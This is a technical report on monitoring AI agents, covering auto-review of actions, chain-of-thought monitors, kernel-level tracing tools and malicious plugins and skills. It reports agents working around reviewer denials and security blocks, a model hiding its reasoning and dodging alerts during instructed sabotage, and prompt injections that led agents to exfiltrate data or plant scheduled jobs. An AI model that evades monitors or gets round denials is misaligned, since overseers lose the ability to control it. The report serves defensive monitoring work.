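3. The reviewer receives the request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, Codex's visible updates and the relevant tool calls and results. It does not receive the hidden reasoning.
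4. The reviewer weighs the risk against what the user asked for, and approves or denies the request with an explanation.
5. After a denial, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. It must not pursue the same result by a workaround.
6. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn.

Users can override a denial for one retry of the same action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users authorize that kind of action.

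Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and submitted 720 for auto-review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without auto-review, it would have stopped to ask about all 720.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely gets in the way. This is weaker evidence of safety, because the same researchers warn that users approve commands they don't understand. In artificial test cases for safety, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections drops to 90.2% when the test includes deletions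 and tampering with data. The researchers say most of the additional misses were not very serious.

Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled the reviewer, and they don't regard auto-review as a guarantee or as a defense against a model that hides its intentions. A denial also works only if the agent accepts it. In a later OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial in 5% of runs, usually by submitting a similar command again, while Astra never tried to get around one.

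### A second model that reads the reasoning

Auto-review leaves out the agent's reasoning, which many safety researchers consider the most valuable evidence. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads this reasoning, usually together with the conversation, the tool calls and their results. The operator prompts it to check whether the agent is doing something harmful or unauthorized, and it returns a judgment of how serious the problem is. Software or a person can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. OpenAI's version gives each problem a priority, and problems with the highest priority trigger an immediate alert to the security team.

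*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. First, models need it for difficult tasks. The transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can complete in one pass. To do more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

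Models can be very open in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote a typical line from an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this sentence doesn't need to work out whether the payment was legitimate, whereas the tool call alone might show only an amount and an account number.

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how much the reasoning adds. In their tests for OpenAI, an agent performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did. For example, the researchers might plant a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer, or ask whether a coding agent tried to cheat. They score the monitor by multiplying two rates:

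g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only the reasoning significantly outperformed monitors given only the tool calls and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made the monitor more accurate.

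An action log is often enough when the action is plainly destructive. OpenAI expects monitors to recognize many severe cases without seeing the agent's reasoning. The reasoning matters more when the action could be an honest mistake. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, for instance, its actions may not reveal whether it tried and failed or deliberately held back.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

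Reasoning has become weaker evidence in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what appeared in it.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing before acting, and what it wrote often left out the evidence a monitor would need. When OpenAI compared passages of similar length, much of the gap disappeared. But on two kinds of test, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In those tests, the researchers' intervention had changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a plausible argument for them in its reasoning without mentioning the intervention.

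Astra's actions, by contrast, gave monitors more evidence than Sol's did. Part of this improvement is misleading, because in one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skillfully. Monitors with access to everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol overall.

To measure how well models control their reasoning, OpenAI gave them ordinary problems with an odd instruction, such as to avoid certain words while thinking. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When a tester told Astra not to think about a history question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly. Before Astra, OpenAI had cited models' poor control over their reasoning as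 a reason to trust monitoring of it, but warned that it didn't know whether control would stay poor.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning that a difficult task requires. It concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. This is more reassuring about elaborate plots than about an office assistant, which could forward a customer list to the wrong address with hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned that some dangerous actions would need little reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown greatly.

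Monitoring works better when it combines sources of evidence. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, monitors with access to its actions did much better than monitors with access only to its reasoning. However, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in OpenAI's production system.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers, but it relies mainly on Astra being better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, so Astra's less informative reasoning could account for some of the difference.

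Future model designs could reduce this evidence further. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. This lets it do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

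Early measurements are less alarming. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two small looped models with four, six and eight loops. Monitoring the reasoning became less accurate with more loops on one group of science and logic tasks when the researchers pressed the models to hide things, but its accuracy stayed fairly stable on the other five groups. Monitoring only the actions was much less accurate overall, and its accuracy sometimes fell faster. On one judgment task, the score for monitoring only the smaller model's actions fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight. The reasoning remained the better evidence in these tests, but results from two small models may not hold for large ones.

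### One call, many processes

The main objection to relying on the runtime is that it doesn't record what the programs started by a shell command do. In AgentSpy's example of the citation checker, the runtime records the command and its output as one call, but not what those programs did.

The gap also weakens the formal check, because Δ is only as good as the monitor's model of each command. Copying a file is easy to model, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model other commands by hand, even in a simple set of tasks, because some commands exist to launch other commands. They consider it impossible to model in advance the scripts that real agents write as they work. Auto-review has a related gap, since it never examines actions that stay within the sandbox's limits. Such actions were 93% of the total in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues.

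A runtime monitor can recover part of the missing information by examining a command's input and output. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the conversation, the runtime already has its text, so a monitor can read it before the script runs. The operator can also require approval for any script the monitor hasn't read. OpenAI advises users to pre-approve narrow commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts with "python". Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest automatically generating a model of each script and including the uncertainty about that model in the risk calculation.

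Reviewing tool results can catch some cases that reviewing commands misses. Suppose the invoice assistant runs a script that prints the access key, although the command didn't mention the key file. The monitor can recognize the key in the output and set r to 1, and the rule then blocks the next external email. But if the script sends the key out itself and prints only the invoice total, the key never appears in the output, and there is no second tool call to block. Detecting that leak requires a record of what the script's processes did, captured in the operating system's kernel or at the network exit.

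The monitor has similar gaps for two more of the assistant's events. If the mail plugin's own code sends the customer data unprompted, the model has made no tool call for the monitor to check, and a plugin that shares the monitor's process might also be able to tamper with the monitor. When a command writes the file that a scheduled program will run tomorrow, the monitor may have the file's full text. But the schedule is on the host, so unless the agent has read it, nothing in the conversation shows that the file will soon run outside the sandbox.

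## The case for monitoring the host

A scheduled program on the host, outside both the sandbox and the agent, will run the invoice assistant's file tomorrow. A monitor in the host's operating system can record the assistant writing the file and the program running it. It can also record the connection the mail plugin opens from the gateway, whether or not the model called the plugin.

Supporters of host monitoring argue that agent software changes quickly, so a monitor written for one version of a runtime may stop working in the next. But every version has to go through the kernel to open a file or start a program, and through the network to reach a model on a provider's server. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that these interfaces change far more slowly than agents do and that no agent can avoid them. A monitor at these interfaces needs no cooperation from the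 agent or its developer, so it works with closed-source agents. It also keeps recording if an attacker alters the agent's own log.

Like AgentSpy's recorders, a host monitor is independent of the agent only while the agent lacks administrator rights. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor and assumes that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel.

### The semantic gap

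The kernel doesn't record the user's request, so a log of files and connections could not show that Astra had no permission to use the secret key. Engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between an agent's task and the low-level events in such a log.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and adds a backdoor to the code. A monitor in the runtime records a script that ran successfully, and a monitor in the kernel records a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate and fit the user's request.

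*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for software that controls agents' actions, says a kernel monitor can enforce fixed bans on addresses, files or system calls without seeing the conversation. But it can't judge whether an action fits the user's request, or whether several permitted actions add up to a violation. The specification therefore recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop to a monitor that has the conversation.

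Security software on company computers already has this problem. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week of records from Windows machines in June 2026, in which coding agents repeatedly triggered rules written to stop intruders. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocks were for access to stored passwords and other credentials. In one example, a popular add-on decrypted browser data to automate a browsing session, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. When Sophos blocked the download tool, Codex switched to a different one, as a human intruder would. Sophos has adjusted some rules but wants others to keep blocking, because reading stored passwords is risky whoever does it.

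### How AgentSight joins prompts to system calls

Zheng and colleagues' monitor, AgentSight, also collects the missing context on the host. An agent encrypts its traffic to the model, so a recorder on the network would capture only unreadable data. But the agent has to pass each request to an encryption library as readable text, and the same library returns the model's decrypted reply. AgentSight attaches probes to the two library functions that handle this text and copies it.

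The probes and the record of system activity both use eBPF. An operator with administrator rights attaches an eBPF program to an event, such as the start of a process, and the program runs whenever that event occurs. The kernel accepts only programs that it can verify will finish and use memory safely. AgentSight uses eBPF programs to record new processes, opened files and network connections. It follows the agent's process and everything that process starts, and discards other events inside the kernel to reduce the volume of data.

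AgentSight then has to work out which system events belong to which model response. It looks for three things:

- The process that caused the event descends from the agent's process.
- The event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, web address or command from the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's response contains an instruction to run a script called totals.py. A fifth of a second later, the runtime starts a shell with totals.py in its command line, so the event matches the response in timing, process ancestry and name. The shell starts Python, which opens a settings file that isn't named in the response. AgentSight can still link this event to the agent's work because the Python process descends from the agent. A second language model then reads the merged record and reports whether it shows signs of an attack.

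Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each job three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program. The average was 2.9%.

They also staged a prompt injection by asking an agent to download and build a program whose documentation pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read a system file that lists the machine's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence in 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated the sequence, with high confidence, as an attack because the agent's actions did not fit its stated task.

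This result is encouraging for a quick attack that the agent carries out itself. But it is a single case, and Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with harmless builds, so it can't provide a detection rate or false-alarm rate. They describe the links between responses and actions as definitive, although timing and matching names are only clues. The second model also reads the attacker's hidden prompt as part of the record, so an attacker might be able to manipulate that model too.

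### When the agent has already exited

Suppose the assistant writes its file at three in the afternoon and exits, and the host's scheduler runs the file at two the next morning. The program doesn't descend from the agent because the scheduler started it, so AgentSight discards its events. Even if the operator recorded the whole machine, the eleven-hour gap would be far outside a half-second window. The filename might match something in the model's response, but that wouldn't prove it is the same file, because another program may have replaced it in the meantime.

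Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that attackers can exploit this gap by having the agent leave something behind for an ordinary system service to run. The later events then look unconnected to the agent.

Harmless agents also leave programs behind, and investigators can struggle to tell these cases from harmful ones. In July 2026, a Claude Code session on a Mac made a local web application reachable from the internet and installed startup entries to keep the connection alive after the session ended. Software from the security company Elastic raised an alert about these entries. Elastic reconstructed the sequence of events but could not establish whether a developer had been managing a dashboard remotely or something more serious had happened.

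Detecting the preparation this way can make it unnecessary to trace the later execution. But it wouldn't help with the invoice assistant, because the nightly schedule already exists and the assistant only has to write an ordinary file in a folder it is allowed to use.

### How AgentLoupe labels files

Bao and colleagues' solution is to attach the connection to the file itself. AgentLoupe captures model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. Whenever an agent sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe creates a numbered label in the kernel and assigns it to the thread that sent the prompt. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

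- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- A file receives the label of a process that writes to it.
- A process receives the label of a file that it opens or executes.
- A network socket, the kernel's endpoint for a connection, receives the label of a process that sends data through it, and can pass the label to a process that receives the data.

With these rules, AgentLoupe could follow the assistant's file overnight. The table assumes that the runtime itself starts the shell and that both share the host's kernel.

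| Time | Event | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The runtime sends the user's request to the model | AgentLoupe creates label 12 for the sending thread |
| 15:01 | The runtime starts a shell | The shell inherits label 12 |
| 15:01 | The shell writes a file to the project folder | The file receives label 12 |
| 15:05 | The agent exits | The file keeps label 12 |
| 02:00 | The scheduler starts a program that opens the file | The program receives label 12 |
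| 02:01 | The program connects to an outside address | The socket receives label 12 |

An investigator who notices the strange connection at two in the morning can look up label 12 and find the conversation from the previous afternoon. This lookup works regardless of how much time has passed or which processes led to the program being launched.

Systems that pass labels between processes and files existed long before AI agents. Such a system could trace the nightly program back to the agent's process. But an always-on gateway may handle many requests in a day, so identifying the process still leaves many conversations to search. AgentLoupe adds a separate label for each model interaction.

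### Two test attacks and the cost of labels

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, an agent installed an hourly job that would open a remote-control connection for an attacker. The scheduler later ran the job outside the agent's process tree. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and linked the connection to the model interaction that had produced the script. A language model then reviewed the linked events, identified the scheduled job and the connection, and assigned threat level 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

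The other attack spanned two agent sessions. The first session wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read for standing guidance. Later, a user made an ordinary request in an independent session, and the agent ran a command the user had not asked for. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the label on the file, using 126 log entries. The reviewing model again assigned threat level 5, with a confidence of 0.90. A runtime monitor that examined only the second session might have found the bad instruction but not its source.

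The second case also shows how AgentLoupe keeps requests apart. When the user of the later session sends a prompt, AgentLoupe creates a new label and links it to the old one. Investigators can then follow the influence of the poisoned file without treating everything in both sessions as one event.

The researchers timed three jobs like those in the AgentSight study and repeated each five times. They also reran AgentSight on the same machine and tested AgentLoupe with label spreading switched off. The percentages give the added running time.

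| Job | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's overhead of at most 8% is tolerable for most purposes. A monitor can't make compilation faster, so the −0.1% result indicates how much of these differences is noise. The large increase for compilation is probably real, since compiling involves many file operations and few model calls.

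### False links and missed links

A label is useful only if it spreads to the right places. Agent-Warden, the monitor from Cui and colleagues, uses a simpler marker that makes the difficulty easy to follow. Each process or file has the value 1 if the monitor has connected it with an agent, and otherwise 0. When information can pass from a source s to a destination d, the destination's new value is

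m′(d) = m(d) ∨ m(s)

where m is the value before the event, m′ is the value after it, and ∨ means "or". If the assistant's shell has the value 1 and writes a file, the file changes from 0 to 1. A program that reads the file afterwards changes to 1 as well, while a program that read it before the assistant's change stays at 0.

But this rule never changes a 1 back to 0. A backup program that reads the project folder picks up the marker from a single file and passes it to everything it writes afterwards. The monitor would then link thousands of files to the agent, although the agent had touched only one.

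Agent-Warden also creates some false links on purpose. When a marked process ends, its parent receives the marker even if the parent never used the result. Cui and colleagues accept this so that a short-lived helper process can't break the trail. They warn that the marker sometimes goes to a system process that has adopted the helper, such as systemd, which starts most services on many Linux machines. Because new processes inherit their parent's marker, services that systemd starts later would be marked too.

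AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a new label for each independent prompt and blocking certain transfers, such as an older label replacing a newer one. Operators can also let labels expire after a set time. A short expiry reduces false links but could remove the label before a delayed attack runs.

Other links can be lost too. Agent-Warden doesn't cover programs that map a file into memory and change it there, or programs that use io_uring, a newer Linux interface for file operations. It also keeps its file markers in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. If the user's computer restarts at midnight to install updates, the program that runs at two has no marker. AgentLoupe stores its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them too.

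AgentLoupe may also be less reliable when a gateway handles several conversations at once. It assigns labels to threads, so if one thread switches between two users' requests, an action could receive the wrong request's label. Neither case study involved simultaneous conversations.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones. Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden more often, running each of two versions 30 times on each of two types of computer, and every run produced the expected links. But all 120 runs used the same prepared sequence of events, so they show only that the software follows its rules reliably, not that the rules work well on a busy machine. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%, but this was also measured on an artificial workload.

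Researchers lack good data for a better test. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), the established data sets for host intrusion detection contain no agent sessions, let alone matching pairs of harmless and malicious ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain. Such a benchmark would need links known to be true, including delayed ones, and plenty of ordinary activity that uses the same files as the agent.

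These monitors also only record what happens. A host monitor can instead hold an operation until it decides whether to allow it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this on Linux by having the kernel pass requests for files, network connections and new processes to a separate checking program before carrying them out. It can also decrypt web traffic and examine the contents. For some other connections, however, the language model that makes the decision gets only the destination and port number, so it has little more context than an ordinary firewall.

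### Encryption libraries and operating systems

The claim that a host monitor needs no cooperation holds best on Linux. AgentLoupe requires Linux 5.17 or later to scan messages, and its system-call probes are for x86-64 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Both AgentLoupe and AgentSight read model traffic by probing OpenSSL or BoringSSL, two widely used encryption libraries.

Even when an agent uses one of these libraries, the monitor may have trouble finding it. According to the documentation for the released software, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include a copy of the library in their own program file, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. AgentSight can usually find the built-in copy when it starts the agent itself, but an operator who attaches it to a running Claude Code session has to specify the program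 file. The software also supports OpenClaw in a Docker container.

The coding program Cursor is harder to monitor. Its encryption code sits inside a program file without the usual function names, and its messages use a binary format instead of readable text. eunomia-bpf says that AgentSight can't trace Cursor's model traffic through eBPF. Programs that use other encryption libraries can also be missed. Heron's makers acknowledge on Product Hunt that the probes in their similar monitoring tool don't automatically cover software that never calls OpenSSL or BoringSSL functions. A model running on the same machine as the agent may exchange messages with it unencrypted, which leaves no encryption call to probe.

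AgentSight also runs on Windows and macOS, but there it reads the session files that agents save. It also uses session files for Cursor. These files can be useful for reviewing a session, but they depend on the agent's own account, and a main reason for monitoring the host was to avoid relying on that account.

A sandbox can also hide activity from the host. Anthropic tells companies that security software on the host can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine that its Cowork assistant uses. The software also can't observe Cowork sessions in the cloud, because these run on other machines.

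### Actions on remote services

Some of an agent's most harmful actions involve very little activity on the host. Suppose the invoice assistant adds a rule to the user's mail account that forwards all future invoices to a stranger. The host records one connection to the mail service, which the assistant uses every day. The mail provider's servers then do the forwarding, even when the user's computer is off.

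If the model requested the rule through a tool call, AgentSight or AgentLoupe may have captured that call in the model's response. If the mail plugin's own code created the rule, there may be no such call, and the kernel attributes the connection to the whole gateway process. AgentLoupe keeps readable text only for traffic it recognizes as prompts, responses or tool calls, so the plugin's request to the mail service would not be in its record.

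Work that passes through several services is even harder to follow. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary audit logs can't reconstruct such work because they record each action locally, without a lasting identifier for the task. The paper proposes attaching one identifier to every event that results from a user's request, including events caused by other agents. This resembles AgentLoupe's label on a larger scale, but AgentLoupe controls the kernel its labels pass through. When a label crosses company boundaries, every service involved has to cooperate.

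### Endpoint-security products

Many companies already have host monitors on their employees' computers. These endpoint-security products record processes, files and connections, raise alerts and block suspected attacks. Until recently, most of them treated an agent as another program. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the result: an agent's commands look the same as the developer's, because they run under the developer's account in programs the developer started.

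Vendors have started by identifying which agents are present on a machine. Microsoft announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) that Defender could recognize more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor, though its documentation for the preview version mentions only Windows. Defender also finds MCP server configurations and shows which accounts and cloud resources an agent could reach. Its inventory is coarse because it counts each combination of user, device and agent type once, so a user running Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device is listed as having one agent.

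Defender's protection against prompt injection works differently from AgentSight. Microsoft says Defender uses the agent's hooks to examine user prompts, proposed tool calls and tool results. It can block an action at these points, but it does not continuously monitor the agent's process for this purpose. The June 2026 documentation lists only Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, as supported. The feature is in preview and requires Windows and Microsoft's beta updates.

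According to a guide by the practitioner Appel, Defender can inspect the network traffic between the model and some agents that lack hooks. This doesn't work if the agent accepts only its provider's own security certificate or uses HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol. Like AgentSight, Defender has to find a point where it can read the traffic.

Techzine reports that host software from CrowdStrike, another large vendor, recognizes more than 1,800 AI applications. CrowdStrike (2026) says that Falcon Guardian, announced in September, can connect prompts, skills and tool calls with the system activity that follows. This would close much of the semantic gap, but only for agents that the product supports. The announcement includes no detection rates or independent test results, and no explanation of how the product would handle a scheduled task that runs after the agent has exited.

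Elastic already had its own software on employees' computers, but it used Cursor's hooks to find out what the agents were doing. A script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in about two months. From these, Elastic found more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. The script didn't collect prompts or the model's reasoning, partly to protect employees' privacy, so Elastic had a good record of what the agents did but not why.

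Microsoft and Elastic both had software on the host but still relied on the runtime for prompts or tool calls, which weakens the claim that host monitoring needs no help from the agent. But hooks are easier to remove than a kernel monitor. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can delete its hook settings or change the script. It recommends keeping a separate inventory of installed agents to help identify computers that have an active agent but no hook events.

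## The case for inspecting plugins, skills and other additions

The invoice assistant received its new skill this morning, before any of the four events. If the skill is malicious, its text was on the disk before monitors in the sandbox, the runtime and the host had any suspicious action to record. Installing an addition changes what an agent will later do, so supporters of inspection argue that operators have to monitor the installed components as well as the agent's behavior.

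Inspecting additions is also a smaller job than monitoring actions. Elastic recorded millions of events but found only a few hundred MCP servers. A security team can examine a few hundred components and can still refuse one at installation.

Some additions also bypass the checks on actions. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that carried out a two-stage attack through the model's context without going through OpenClaw's checks on commands. They conclude that none of OpenClaw's runtime policies covers how skills are distributed. Only 28 of the 470 security advisories they studied concern plugins and skills, but that number had quadrupled in two months.

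Banning additions would deprive agents of the ones that help. A survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cites a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points.

### How additions enter and take effect

| Addition | How it enters | When it takes effect | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Somebody installs it from a registry, a code repository or a folder | Installation can run code at once; OpenClaw needs a restart to load changed plugin code | New files, a version number and a settings entry |
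| Skill | The user or the agent downloads or writes it | In OpenClaw, at the agent's next turn | New or changed files in the skill folder |
| MCP server | Somebody adds a program or web address to the agent's settings | When the runtime connects and loads the list of tools | A settings entry; updates to a remote server leave no file on the machine |
| Hook or configuration file | The user, an installer or the agent edits the settings | When the runtime reloads them, sometimes without a restart | A changed file |
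| Instruction file | It comes with a downloaded project, or the user or the agent writes it | When the runtime next puts it into the prompt | A changed file, often with no sign of who wrote the text |

A plugin can do harm before anyone uses it, because installing or updating a plugin runs executable code, as OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns. Plugins and runtimes also depend on libraries that other people maintain. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes how an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used library, and released a version that fetched a remote-control program during installation. The malicious version reached machines running OpenClaw, although their owners had not chosen to install anything suspicious.

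An agent can install an addition itself. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, describe an agent that confused the official tool for OpenClaw's skill registry with a package whose name differed by one letter. The agent installed the package on the host, where part of the code ran before crashing.

Agents can also change their own settings. In OpenClaw, an agent requests a lasting configuration change through a separate tool, which checks the current run's permissions. Under the default setting, Full Access, permitted changes take effect without anyone's approval, though they are visible in the configuration afterward.

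Instruction files include the standing guidance coding agents read in a project and the files where an assistant stores its memories. AgentLoupe's second test attack used such a file to carry an instruction from one session to the next. These files are hard to police because agents are supposed to write to some of them, so an inspector needs to know whether new text came from the user, the agent or a web page the agent had read.

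### Changes after approval

Approving a component once is not enough if it can change afterwards. OpenClaw lets operators run their own check on every new skill or plugin, but this check runs at installation, so it would presumably miss later edits to a skill already on the disk. OpenClaw can load the edited skill in the middle of a session.

Such edits can happen quickly. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, a malicious request caused an agent to overwrite a skill's instructions, schedule ten recurring jobs and store false results in its long-term memory, all in 23 seconds. A nightly inventory would have found the altered skill hours later.

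An MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. When the runtime connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide which tool to use. Suppose the user approves an invoice search tool on Monday. On Friday the server sends a new description with an instruction to include the customer's bank details in every search. The tool has the same name, and if the server is on somebody else's machine, no file on the user's computer has changed. Security researchers call this a "rug pull", according to Koc, Erichsen and colleagues in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

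A runtime can detect the new description by saving the approved one and comparing the two at each connection, but it can't detect a server that keeps its description and changes what it does with the data. Voice assistant marketplaces had this weakness years ago. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that found developers could change the software on their own servers after Amazon had approved it.

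Skills can do the same by fetching instructions or code from a web address each time they run. The security company Snyk (2026) found this in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and in 21% of the skills it had confirmed as malicious. The skill's own files stay the same, so a reviewer could approve them without knowing what the skill will fetch later.

### How many malicious skills were on ClawHub?

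Many accounts of the problem cite two figures from February 2026, 341 malicious skills and a rate of 36.8%. The figures come from different studies and measure different things.

The count of 341 comes from Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). Koi, a company that sells tools for vetting software, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and attributed 335 of the 341 to what appeared to be a single campaign. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, video summarizers or updaters, and their instructions included a step for the user to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. On Macs, the malware stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One Koi researcher validated every finding, but Koi did not publish an estimate of how many malicious skills it had missed.

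The 36.8% is the share of skills with at least one security flaw, of any severity, in Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. It includes skills with passwords left in the text by mistake and skills that merely read untrusted web pages. Human reviewers confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. Snyk's headline confuses these categories. It reads "Prompt Injection in 36%" and "1467 Malicious Payloads", but the article describes 1,467 skills with flaws and reports prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. Snyk's research version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), leads with the 76 confirmed cases.

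| Source and date | Skills examined | What the source counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
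| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | Registry's verdict "malicious" | 206 | 0.3% |

Koi's count more than doubled in its update, but the share fell because the registry grew even faster. Other estimates vary as widely. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious, while Jiang and colleagues put the campaign Koi discovered at nearly 1,200 skills. The last row of the table doesn't establish that the danger has receded, because it covers only skills that were public that day and relies on automated judgment. The safest conclusion is that malicious skills were common enough in February for an ordinary user to come across one.

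### What the registry has changed

When Snyk did its scan, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without review. On 9 February, Verma (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* that ClawHub would scan every upload with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus programs.

TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the ClawHub registry calculates a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If there is no match or no earlier AI analysis, the registry uploads the skill, and a language model assesses what the code does. The registry approves skills that the model judges benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called the scanning "one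 layer" of a wider security program.

By the end of May, ClawHub had added more checks. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describe a pipeline in which three scanners examine each skill. A language model then combines their findings with information about the publisher and rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. The registry also produces a short document describing the skill and its risks. Digital signing was still a proposal.

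On the user's own machine, OpenClaw relies heavily on these checks. It warns before installing a plugin from an unfamiliar source, but treats ClawHub packages as coming from a trusted one. It has no built-in local check that blocks dangerous code during installation. Operators can supply their own check, which examines the files before installation and returns "allow", "warn" or "block". After a warning, a person has to confirm the installation. Automatic installations that can't ask for confirmation stay blocked.

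### Hashes, allowlists and signatures

The simplest inspection checks whether a component is the one somebody approved. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. An operator can store each component's fingerprint at approval, recalculate it before the runtime loads the component, and block loading if the two differ.

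An allowlist names the components the agent may load, and OpenClaw has one for plugins. OpenClaw also recommends pinning plugins to an exact version, so that a new release isn't installed unless the operator chooses it. This would have protected operators from the poisoned Axios release if they had also pinned the libraries their plugins depend on.

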